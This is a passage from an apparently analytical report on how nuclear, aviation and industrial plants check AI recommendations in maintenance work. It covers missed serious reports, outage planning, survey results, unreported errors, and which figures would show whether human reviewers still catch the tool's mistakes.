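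In most plants, a committee screens incoming reports. The consultancy ScottMadden goes beyond speeding up this process and asks whether every report still needs to reach the committee. In its approach, the tool would classify the reports and people would concentrate on the exceptions. If the tool classed a serious report as routine, the committee would never see it.

Average accuracy would not reveal this problem. Suppose a reactor produces 6,000 reports a year, of which 120 are serious, and the tool wrongly classes 6 of the serious ones as routine. If it makes no other mistakes, it is 99.9% accurate, but it has missed one in 20 serious reports. Spot checks wouldn't help much either. If the plant reviewed 500 of the reports the tool had classed as routine, it would find, on average, only about 0.5 of the 6 missed reports. A better test is to give the tool old reports whose seriousness is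 already known and count the serious ones it misses.

Plants also use AI to plan outages, when they shut a reactor down for refuelling and maintenance. Fox says that one outage involves about 15,000 activities and that AI is good at pointing out missing tasks, especially for younger, inexperienced schedulers. ScottMadden considers outage planning tools among the least mature, because plants have recorded their past schedules inconsistently. Both could be right, since plants can adopt a tool before it works well.

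Younger schedulers might benefit most from such a tool, but they are the least likely to notice what it has left out. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists far more often than very experienced ones. An outage planner could reduce this risk by using the tool only to add tasks to a list a person has already drawn up from the plant's procedures.

According to ScottMadden, the strongest evidence that AI has lasting value comes from reactor core design, where operators have documented fuel savings over several operating cycles, and from weld image inspection, where AI has reduced the time needed. These results are better evidence than a planner's estimate of hours saved, but they don't show how often reviewers missed a wrong recommendation.

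POWER also reports a rare example of an operating result from a process plant. A manager at Schneider Electric, which makes industrial control equipment, said a national oil company had used its AI to cut unplanned shutdowns of one processing unit by 25%. The manager recommends starting with AI that only advises, then letting software control one process after another as operators come to trust it. A manager at ABB, a competitor, thinks a lack of trust rather than technology is holding back autonomous plants.

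Trust is a poor reason to stop checking, because it can grow when people have stopped looking for errors. A plant should remove a reviewer only on the basis of counted errors, including those on the rare jobs where a mistake would be most dangerous.

### What aviation professionals think

Airport Industry-News reports that an EASA survey on AI ethics presented aviation professionals across Europe with eight hypothetical uses of AI and measured their comfort, trust and acceptance. Acceptance averaged 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds of respondents had reservations. Their concerns included the limits of AI performance, accountability and safety. A majority wanted strong regulation and supervision by EASA and national authorities.

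The survey gives regulators a good idea of what the profession would accept. It can't show how people behave with a real tool, because the uses it described were hypothetical and people who distrust a machine may still follow it. In Skitka's study, for example, students underestimated how often their automated monitor worked, yet followed most of its wrong instructions.

Respondents also worried that staff would lose their skills if AI took over their tasks. Such a loss matters for approval because a reviewer who no longer matches parts to drawings by hand may find it harder to notice a wrong match. A survey can't show whether this worry is justified. To find out, a company would have to test the same inspectors without the tool every year or so.

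### Errors that nobody reports

None of these accounts describes a wrong AI recommendation that affected real maintenance. That is weak evidence that the tools are safe, partly because most of the accounts come from organisations that bought, sold or invested in them. Organisations rarely announce failed projects. Entrepreneur en Español's *La IA está cambiando el mantenimiento empresarial* cites an S&P Global finding that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI projects in 2025 before putting them into use, up from 17% a year earlier. That figure covers businesses in general, but companies have probably abandoned maintenance projects too.

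Confidential reports are a better place to look for errors. Mechanics and engineers can describe mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the US, or to CHIRP, an independent programme in the UK, without their employers learning who filed the report. A good report could show how a wrong recommendation got past two people, but because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports wouldn't show how often this happens.

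A lack of reports would show even less, because somebody would have to notice the error, trace it to the tool and decide to report it. A mechanic who finds a step missing from a work card may not know whether a planner or a language model wrote the card, and would probably just report a bad work card. Accident investigators would have the same difficulty unless the company had kept a record of each recommendation the tool made. Reports about nuclear submarines may never become public.

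A lack of reported escapes proves little about how often they happen. If 1,000 jobs produce no reported escapes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 1,000, assuming every escape comes to light. If only one in ten does, the rate could be as high as about 30 in 1,000. Even this rough estimate needs the number of jobs, which these announcements don't give.

### The figures that approval depends on

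A site with a release gate could collect much more useful figures from its own maintenance system. Each of them would need some care.

| Figure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes | Wrong recommendations that reached operations | Nobody counts the ones that did no visible harm |
| Rejected recommendations | How often reviewers disagreed with the tool | A low number can mean a good tool or careless reviewers |
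| Emergency overrides | How often staff let a job continue despite the gate | The number falls if staff find an unofficial way round the gate |
| Lapsed approvals caught | Changes that the gate detected before work continued | The number rises when a site records changes better |

Rejected recommendations would be the easiest to count, but the count is easy to misread because it leaves out the errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers at two sites each reject 4% of a tool's recommendations. At one site, the tool is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch four in five errors, so the errors they miss make up 1% of all recommendations. At the other, the tool is wrong 8% of the time and reviewers catch only half of the errors, so they miss 4%.

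Planting known errors in the drafts would help tell these sites apart, because it measures the reviewers' performance separately from the tool's. It would take up some of the time the tool saves, but there may be plenty available. Schedule planning used to take 160 hours at Electric Boat, which is enough time for 640 reviews at 15 minutes each.
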